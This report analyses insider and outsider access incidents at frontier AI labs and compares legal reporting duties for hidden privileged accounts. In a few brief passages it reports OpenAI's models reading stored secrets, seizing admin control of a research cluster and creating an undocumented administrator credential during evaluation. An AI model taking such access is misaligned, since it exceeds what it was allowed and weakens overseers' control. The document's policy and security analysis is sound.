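Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release and offered it to about 50 organisations so they could find flaws in their own systems. On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

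The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a group that met in a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access to the model.

The evidence about how the group got in is weaker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. It worked out the model's web address partly from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. All of this comes from press reports that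 rely on people close to the group.

In an early statement, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. None of these accounts suggests that the group copied the model's weights.

Knowing the guessed web address, which much of the coverage stressed, would not have been enough if the system had checked whether this contractor was allowed to use this model. Perhaps the contractor was entitled to evaluate Mythos and shared a login that had the right permissions. Or perhaps the job covered only other models, and the login gave more access than the job required. The claim about other unreleased models fits the second explanation slightly better, though an evaluator might legitimately have needed access to several. Narrower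 permissions would have prevented the access in the second case, but they would not stop an entitled evaluator from letting friends use an account.

Anthropic said it was responding to a report, so its own monitoring may have missed the group for two weeks. The users reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays that they still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

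David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. A simple calculation partly supports his claim. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing that access in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does so that month is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. However, the reported leak came from a contractor that evaluates models, so a count of staff at the approved organisations could have left out the person responsible.

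The April reports leave the outcome open, including how many people used the model and when Anthropic ended their access.

### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into OpenAI's main code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It took them less than 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026).

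The hackers began at OpenAI's public developer forum, which runs on Discourse, another company's software. OpenAI's staff could log in with their ordinary OpenAI accounts. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* explains that the login tokens carried more permissions than the forum needed. The tokens also gave access to the employee's ChatGPT account and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which one employee had connected to the company's repository. Each connection had a purpose, but together they gave the tokens on the forum's server access to OpenAI's internal code. A reviewer checking only the forum would probably have rated it as a system of little importance.

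To prove what they could do, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. Hacktron says it then stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further it could go. It thought it could in theory also have reached staff's Slack messages and emails, because employees can connect those services to their accounts.

OpenAI's review found limited reads of metadata and commits, which are records of past edits. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hacktron, because a commit contains the lines that someone changed, and opening one can reveal a little code without browsing the files. Inc. Russia, a business magazine citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that people familiar with OpenAI's systems said the repository holds no model weights.

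Discourse learned of its flaw on 25 July and fixed it that day. OpenAI fixed the login problem about 14 hours after receiving the report, reduced the tokens' permissions and revoked the affected sessions. It paid the team $6,500. Hacktron made the test public about eight weeks later, on 18 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

Other researchers describe a slower response. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), cites independent researchers who found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages. The researchers also found ways to see the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Both accounts may be true, because a company can fix one reported flaw within a day and overlook others.

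### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software Anthropic buys from other firms. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October. Neither company named the vendors.

The headline figure of 12 hours covers only the agents' work on the vendors' software. Inc. Russia, citing the Post, reports that Anthropic says Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* also mentions several days of failed attempts.

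The two companies agree on much of what happened. Cathedral reported that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

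Anthropic says that Cathedral broke the rules of its bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral says that it minimised its access to data, in line with accepted practice.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have obvious interests. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral's founders include Marko Elez, who had published a working xAI key the year before.

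The complaint about disclosure is more serious for an access audit. If a tester's agents created a token or copied a password and the tester's report left it out, the company would have to find that access itself. Nobody has said publicly that this happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's logs and the agents' records could show whether it did, but neither company has released them.

On national security, Anthropic is right that Cathedral did not get the code or the weights. But Slack messages can still contain valuable technical knowledge, as RAND warned in its study of algorithmic insights, and outsiders can't tell how sensitive these were. Alex Stamos, chief of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. These reports include no other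 assessment from someone who had seen the findings and worked for neither side.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It did not say how much of the activity the monitoring had flagged. The agents had already reached salaries and transcripts by the time Anthropic acted, so the monitoring limited the intrusion but did not prevent it.

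Infobae concludes from these two tests, and from a recorder hidden in an OpenAI meeting room, that AI laboratories guard their models closely but run their offices on the same software as ordinary companies. The description of the offices seems fair, but the three incidents provide no evidence that the models are secure. The recorder did not test their security. Hacktron stopped before trying to go further, and Cathedral says that it limited what it opened, whereas a hostile intruder would have continued.

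### What OpenAI's own staff could see

In early November, Reuters reported on OpenAI's internal security, citing five people familiar with the matter. According to the version on NDTV, staff had raised concerns, including with the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

They complained mainly about the repository that Hacktron reached. OpenAI kept most of its code there, so anyone with access could also see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some research documents were on GitHub and Slack. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

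OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so the two sides may be describing different periods. Even if the weights are stored elsewhere, an edited deployment script might still reach them. Most staff could presumably only propose such changes for review, as Hacktron did, but Reuters doesn't say who could approve them.

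Three of the sources also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated test environments) where researchers try out new models. Employees often changed these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, but did not directly dispute the claim about the past. An unreviewed change can create access that appears in no inventory, even if the employee only wanted to make an experiment run.

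Reuters also mentions an earlier case, in which an outsider hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If that is right, a single employee's login would have been enough to read them.

### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. He is charged only with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

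His alleged use of OpenAI's software falls within the scope of an access audit, though a hidden recorder does not. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, the criminal complaint says that he used an internal AI tool between 17 August and 16 September to ask about the company's meeting rooms. He allegedly asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff, and which meetings a particular room would host that day. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that he also repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In one case he allegedly asked for internal context such as Slack messages.

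These are allegations, but they show how an internal search tool can change how much an employee can find with his login. If the tool searches with the employee's own permissions, it finds only what he could already open, though it saves him weeks of looking. If it searches through a service account that can read everyone's calendars and channels, he can learn things he couldn't have found with his own account. The public reports don't identify which design OpenAI used. An auditor would need to ask, because the second design lets every user of the tool read whatever the service account can.

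OpenAI identified Alfozan as a suspect after finding and examining the recorder, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The complaint gives dates for his questions, which suggests that the tool kept a record of them. Those records helped the investigation, but there is no public sign that the questions raised an alarm when he asked them. Flagging them would have been difficult, since many employees have good reason to ask who is in a meeting room.

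In October, prosecutors described a possible danger to national security, but they later told the court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another country. At a hearing in November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse nevertheless released him on a $1 million bond, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The bail ruling did not decide whether he is guilty. The court has scheduled his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for more time.

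OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. This statement doesn't rule out authorized access, since an engineer could see a good deal of code as part of his job.

In one comparable case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. When the Justice Department charged him, it said Google had given him access to such material for his work.

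### Unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 involved the ability to change a model's behaviour. In the first, users noticed in February that Grok had been told to ignore certain sources on Musk and Trump. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reversed it.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing the model to give a specific response on a political topic. It acknowledged that this person had bypassed its review of prompt changes, but did not name anyone. Everything known about who made these changes comes from the company, which had an obvious reason to blame an individual.

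Both changes quickly altered what many people read, and neither required access to the weights or training code. They came three months apart, so whatever xAI did after the first did not prevent the second. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for odd instructions, but only if the published version is the one in use.

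### Stored secrets and what OpenAI changed

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

By 8 July, OpenAI had already removed exposed credentials, revoked those that the models' agents were using and tightened access to the affected service. But revoking the known credentials left other ways in, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters 11 days later.

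The measures OpenAI announced afterwards are broader:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| August | AI models that search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections |
| 26 August | More isolated test environments, restricted internet access and tighter control over who and what can reach model weights |
| 3 November | Another internal security sprint, with Cathedral as a partner, and higher bug bounties |
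| 18 November | Restructured research systems that limit a model's privileges and cut whole clusters off from the internet |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes the August search for excessive permissions, which bears most directly on undocumented access. Unlike an ordinary access review, the search can find two permissions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together, as the forum login and the Codex connection were.

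OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, which is a reason to keep such searches running. A company that reviews access once a quarter could leave a new route open for almost three months. The report also recommends several independent controls for each purpose, on the assumption that an intruder will defeat some of them.

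OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company applying the same approach to its models, in effect treating a model under test as a user who might abuse its privileges. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on limiting what a model can reach, because it can't yet be sure that the model will behave. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the new environment, and it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

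OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, and that they had found and fixed several serious problems. In a 3 November announcement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), OpenAI more than quadrupled its rewards for critical findings. Exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000, compared with the $6,500 it paid Hacktron. OpenAI chose to work with Cathedral only a week after Anthropic's complaints about the firm became public.

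Anthropic took the affected services offline after Cathedral's test and restored them only when the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws. This precaution was sensible but relied on the vendors' word. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the routes are closed. Such verification matters because a vendor's fix can fail, as Contec's December patch did.

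OpenAI's announcements describe sensible controls, but outsiders would need figures to judge how much has changed. The most useful evidence would be how many people and programs could read the weights before and after the work, and the results of an outside attempt to bypass the new limits.

### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases, the access worked as configured, but it was too broad or nobody monitored it closely.

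| Case | Access involved | What went wrong with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | A contractor's login | Others used it, and it may have covered too many models | Press report; Anthropic confirmed an investigation |
| Hacktron | Employees' forum tokens | They also opened ChatGPT and Codex accounts | Researchers' account; OpenAI fixed the flaw |
| Cathedral | Vendors' software inside Anthropic | Flaws in it led to internal data | Statements by both companies |
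| OpenAI's repository | Ordinary staff accounts | They showed projects unrelated to the person's work | Press report with unnamed sources; partly disputed |
| Alfozan | An employee's use of an AI tool | He allegedly looked up meetings he had no part in | Allegation |
| Grok's prompt | Staff permission to edit it | One change bypassed review | Company statement |
| Google | An employee's access for his work | He stole what he could see | Jury verdict; Justice Department on his access |

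Software flaws mattered in Hacktron's and Cathedral's tests and in OpenAI's July incident, but a flaw in a public forum would have been a much smaller problem if the tokens there had given access only to the forum. Fixing each flaw as it appears leaves the broad permission in place, and someone could exploit it through another flaw.

Several of these accounts would have passed a check for undocumented access. The employee whose account Hacktron entered was presumably on OpenAI's staff list, and so was Alfozan. An auditor could have found a problem with either only by comparing the person's effective permissions with what the job required.

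Some people in the industry would say that faster research justifies broad access. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Restricting the shared repository probably would slow some people down. Other permissions don't help research, such as the one that let a forum login also open Codex, which OpenAI could remove within a day with little disruption. An audit can start with permissions like this one, then move on to those that researchers would miss.

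### Whether anyone has confirmed a hidden account

No company, court or investigator has publicly confirmed in any of these cases that a person deliberately created a hidden account at a frontier AI developer. The closest case is one reported by Axios, in which another of OpenAI's internal models created a new administrator credential during a separate test run on 19 July. This was undocumented privileged access, and no employee had asked for it. But OpenAI says that its models were trying to complete their evaluations, and Axios does not report that this model tried to conceal the credential.

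The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such accounts exist. The reported incidents became known because outsiders broke in, journalists found sources or somebody noticed a recorder, not because anyone searched systematically for hidden accounts. Juniper's planted password became public only because the company reviewed its own code and chose to announce what it had found. If an AI developer never did such a review, or quietly deleted what it found, there could be no publicly confirmed case even if hidden accounts had existed.

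## Legal duties compared: regulated software and frontier AI models

An AI developer that found a hidden administrator account on the system that stores its model weights would probably not have to tell any regulator. A company that found one in a medical device might well have to, even if nobody had misused it. Device law can require a report when there is a risk of harm, while American laws on frontier AI mostly require one only after a death or an injury. The European rules for AI developers go further, but they also don't require a report about an account that nobody is known to have used.

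### Consumer products, medical devices and card payments

In April 2024, regulations under the United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 banned universal default passwords on consumer products that connect to the internet or a network. Each password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers also can't number passwords in an obvious series, such as "router001" and "router002". The Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a company to fix a product, stop selling it or recall it. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

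The ban covers only some hidden access. A secret password shared by every router would break the rule, but the rule could be enforced only if someone found the password. The ban would not cover ENDLESSDOORS, the hidden function in ZBT's routers, because it needed no password. The regulations also leave out cryptographic keys and API keys, and they exempt medical devices and most ordinary computers.

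The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, though not to medical devices, which have their own regulation. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to protect their products against unauthorised access and ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under these rules, Dell would have had 24 hours to report its hard-coded password, because attackers were using it, but Avantra would not have had to report its leftover account, which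 is not known to have been exploited.

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new medical device with software and an internet connection must show the FDA how it will find and fix vulnerabilities. Congress added this requirement in December 2022. The manufacturer must also list the commercial and open-source components in its software. That list would help find a backdoor inherited from someone else's code, but not an extra login in the manufacturer's own code. The FDA's guidance advises against hard-coded passwords. After a device is on sale, the manufacturer must report many of the corrections it makes, and the FDA can inspect its factories and records.

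The most precise rules on service accounts are contractual. Companies that handle card payments agree to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which since March 2025 has required them to give each service account only the privileges it needs and to review those privileges periodically. If a person could log in with a service account, its password must not appear in scripts or source code. Normally nobody should log in with one. When someone has to, the company must record the reason, get a manager's approval and be able to trace every action to an individual. The company may enable a supplier's remote login only while the supplier needs it.

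No comparable rule applies to a service account that reads model weights, unless the same system happens to handle card payments.

### The EU's rules for frontier models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

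"Adequate" could mean almost anything, but a code of practice published in July 2025 makes it more specific. Developers who sign the code agree to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights;
- authorise only the people and software that need access to the weights, and audit this access at least every six months;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights;
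- set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders.

This rule comes closest to requiring an access inventory among the AI rules compared here. But a developer could satisfy it with an ordinary access review, which misses unlisted accounts.

The code also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident, including one in which somebody copies the weights or the model copies itself. The developer has five days from learning of the breach to send a first report, even if nobody has been hurt. The code is voluntary, however, and Meta declined to sign it. A developer can instead try to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

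The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It also asked for information about developers' security practices during 2026. A company has good reason to check before it answers a formal request, because under the Act an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

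### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply even to developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models.

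California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). "Internal" parties include employees, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same wording. None of the three laws lists particular controls, such as an access inventory or a limit on how many people can read the weights.

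A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined, so a specific promise has some legal force. If a framework says that the company records every account with access to its weights, an undocumented account could put the company in breach. A promise of "industry-leading access controls" would be much harder to enforce, which gives developers a reason to keep the wording vague.

The reporting duty is narrower. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied a frontier model's weights, that part of the definition would not apply until someone was hurt or killed as a result. By then the developer might be unable to connect the harm to the theft.

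New York's law was originally broader. According to the National Law Review, the version signed in December 2025 listed theft of weights and unauthorized access to them among reportable incidents, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced this with California's definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. The earlier version's risk test was already meant to exclude minor mistakes, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, which weakens the argument that the narrower definition spares the state reports about them.

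Another part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This might cover a model that creates an administrator account for itself. The OpenAI model that did so in July 2026 may not have been in such a test, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that the incident did not qualify because nobody has publicly reported any deception.

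SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition of an incident, which also includes unauthorized access to weights that causes property damage or loss. This doesn't widen what the company must report, but it helps determine which employees the chapter protects, because protection depends on being responsible for the risk of such incidents. A security engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of weights would therefore have a stronger claim to protection.

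Reporting deadlines and regulators differ by state. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from the time a developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. All three states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

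Illinois has gone furthest on inspection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, and must assess its internal controls. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary materials but lets the company require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking copies. The state receives a redacted report. An auditor could use these powers to search for undocumented accounts, but the law doesn't require this.

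New York may tighten its rules without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) emphasises that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write regulations under the RAISE Act, a power California's agency lacks. The department already requires banks and insurers to limit the number of privileged accounts and review access at least once a year. It could try to apply similar rules to model weights, though a developer might object that this goes beyond implementing the Act.

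The department opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million each time. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A proposed second RAISE Act would impose the same fines for each day of a violation, according to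 PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also require annual outside audits and have a senior officer certify the company's filings.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and the New York and California laws are prime targets. Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. An auditor appointed under the accord could examine privileged access, but if a company refused, no regulator could use the accord to compel it.

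### Reports on internal model use

The state laws do require regular reports on one subject close to privileged access, the catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of this risk, normally every three months, though Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider asking New York for a less frequent schedule. These assessments should cover models that get around oversight, and a careful one would say which systems those models can reach.

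In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format that would satisfy reporting requirements in California, New York and the EU. They note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so rules that apply only from public release would have missed that period. Under their proposal, whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe.

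The report would assess means, motive and opportunity for two threats, a model that misbehaves by itself and an insider who misuses it. An undocumented account with access to the weights most directly affects opportunity, so the report would understate opportunity if nobody had looked for such accounts. Maheshwari and colleagues would share the indicators of insider threat mainly with regulators, in confidence. This is sensible because a public list of who can reach the weights would also help a spy choose whom to approach.

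Neither the laws nor this proposal gives the regulator a way to check the figures on the company's own systems.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. OpenAI is apparently still private. Google and Meta have been listed for years.

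Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, and if it is, disclose it within four business days of that decision. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety, and might well do so if somebody stole a frontier model.

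Theft of Anthropic's most valuable weights would very likely be material. An unused hidden account probably would not be, and it might not count as an incident, because the rule requires an "unauthorized occurrence". But if an employee had secretly created the account, its creation could arguably qualify as one.

Public companies must also test their internal controls over financial reporting. An auditor might check who has administrator rights in the accounting system and whether employees who left still have logins. Newly public companies are normally exempt for their first annual report, so Anthropic's first full assessment is likely to come in early 2028. These tests are a good model for an access audit, but they cover systems that feed the company's accounts, such as billing and payroll, and would rarely include the systems that store model weights.

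In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into, partly under a law that requires companies to control access to their assets. The SEC argued that these assets included software and databases. A federal judge rejected this in July 2024, ruling that the law was about financial accounting. He let the SEC pursue a separate claim that SolarWinds had misled investors by exaggerating its password and access controls on its website, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before a verdict. Even so, a publicly traded AI developer should be careful about announcing that only a few people can reach its weights if it has never looked for undocumented accounts.

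Shareholders have little direct power to make Anthropic audit its systems for undocumented privileged access. According to The Tech Portal, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

### The regimes compared

The table's last column shows who can order a company to fix or withdraw a product. None of these regimes has a specific procedure for ordering an AI developer to delete an account.

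| Regime | What the company must report | To whom | How fast | Who may inspect | Who can order a fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK password ban | A product that breaks the rules | The regulator, importers and sellers; sometimes customers | As soon as possible | Office for Product Safety and Standards | The same office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws under attack; severe security incidents | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National market authorities | National market authorities |
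| FDA device rules | Corrections that reduce a risk to health; deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | FDA | 10 working days after starting a correction; usually 30 days for injuries | FDA | FDA, if serious harm is likely |
| Payment-card standard | Suspected theft of card data | The company's bank and the card brands | Set by each brand | Approved assessors and investigators | No public authority; banks and brands can impose penalties |
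| EU AI Act and its code | Serious incidents, including stolen weights under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious security breach | European Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Nobody named in the law | Nobody; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Nobody named in the law | Nobody; the Attorney General can seek fines |
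| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | A private auditor each year from 2028 | Nobody; the Attorney General can seek fines |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | – | – | Outside auditors, with the company's agreement | Nobody |
| US stock-market listing | Material cybersecurity incidents | Investors, through an SEC filing | 4 business days after judging it material | Financial auditors, for financial systems; SEC in an investigation | Nobody |

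### One hidden account under both sets of rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an American manufacturer finds an undocumented administrator account in software that hospitals use to manage infusion pumps. The FDA regulates the software as a medical device. The manufacturer sees no sign that anyone has misused the account, but a person who knew the password could change a patient's dose.

The manufacturer must first judge the risk to patients. That risk is serious here, so removing the account is a correction that reduces a risk to health. If work on the correction starts on 8 March, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA within ten working days, by 22 March. Under FDA guidance from 2016, the manufacturer can skip this report if it knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw, belongs to a group that shares information about such flaws, tells customers within 30 days of learning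 about the flaw, and distributes a fix within 60. Hospitals would then hear about the account by 31 March and have the fix by 30 April.

Either the FDA or the hospitals would therefore find out. But if the account could only change the colour of a menu, the manufacturer could remove it in a routine update and report nothing. A hospital that found the account would also have no duty to tell the FDA, because hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Most hospitals would presumably call the manufacturer.

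Suppose that on the same day a publicly listed AI developer finds an undocumented administrator account on its weight storage. The account can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and again there is no sign of misuse.

The three state laws require no report, since nobody has died or been injured and no model has deceived anyone. The EU's code also requires no report, because there has been no known breach, but the developer might have to update the safety documents it gives the AI Office if the discovery seriously undermined its claims about security. It would probably not have to tell investors. The account might also violate the developer's own published framework, which could lead to a fine, but the laws do not separately require the developer to report that violation. The developer could close the account on 1 March without anyone outside the company knowing.

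The developer's duties change if the logs then show that someone used the account. Suppose it discovers on Monday 15 March that an outsider copied the weights. If it signed the EU's code, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 20 March. If its executives decide on 17 March that the theft is material, it must tell investors by 23 March. The state laws still don't require anything until someone is hurt.

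Much of this depends on what the developer's logs recorded. "Not known to have been misused" can mean that the company checked three years of complete records, or that it had no records to check. A developer with logs as poor as Fujitsu's early Horizon logs might never learn enough to trigger a report, so the rules unintentionally favour companies that keep fewer records.

### Would device-style rules suit AI developers?

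The best argument for device-style rules is that they involve an outside regulator before anyone is hurt. A device manufacturer has to report when it corrects a serious risk, and inspectors can check its records afterwards, as they did at Contec. The FDA can also warn users quickly, as it did about Contec's monitor. Early reporting matters for AI developers because theft of weights can't be undone. If the first report comes after an injury, the people who need to act will have missed their best chance to prevent harm.

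The objection is strong when applied to approval before sale, which is also part of device regulation. A voting system or an infusion pump can stay the same for years, but a company that serves an AI model may change its instructions, filters and software several times a day. The FDA aims to decide the most common type of device application within 90 days of its own review time. By then, the AI service would no longer match the one submitted for approval. Approval also comes at the wrong time, because a model's weights are worth stealing for weeks or months before release, and the list of people who can access them may change every day.

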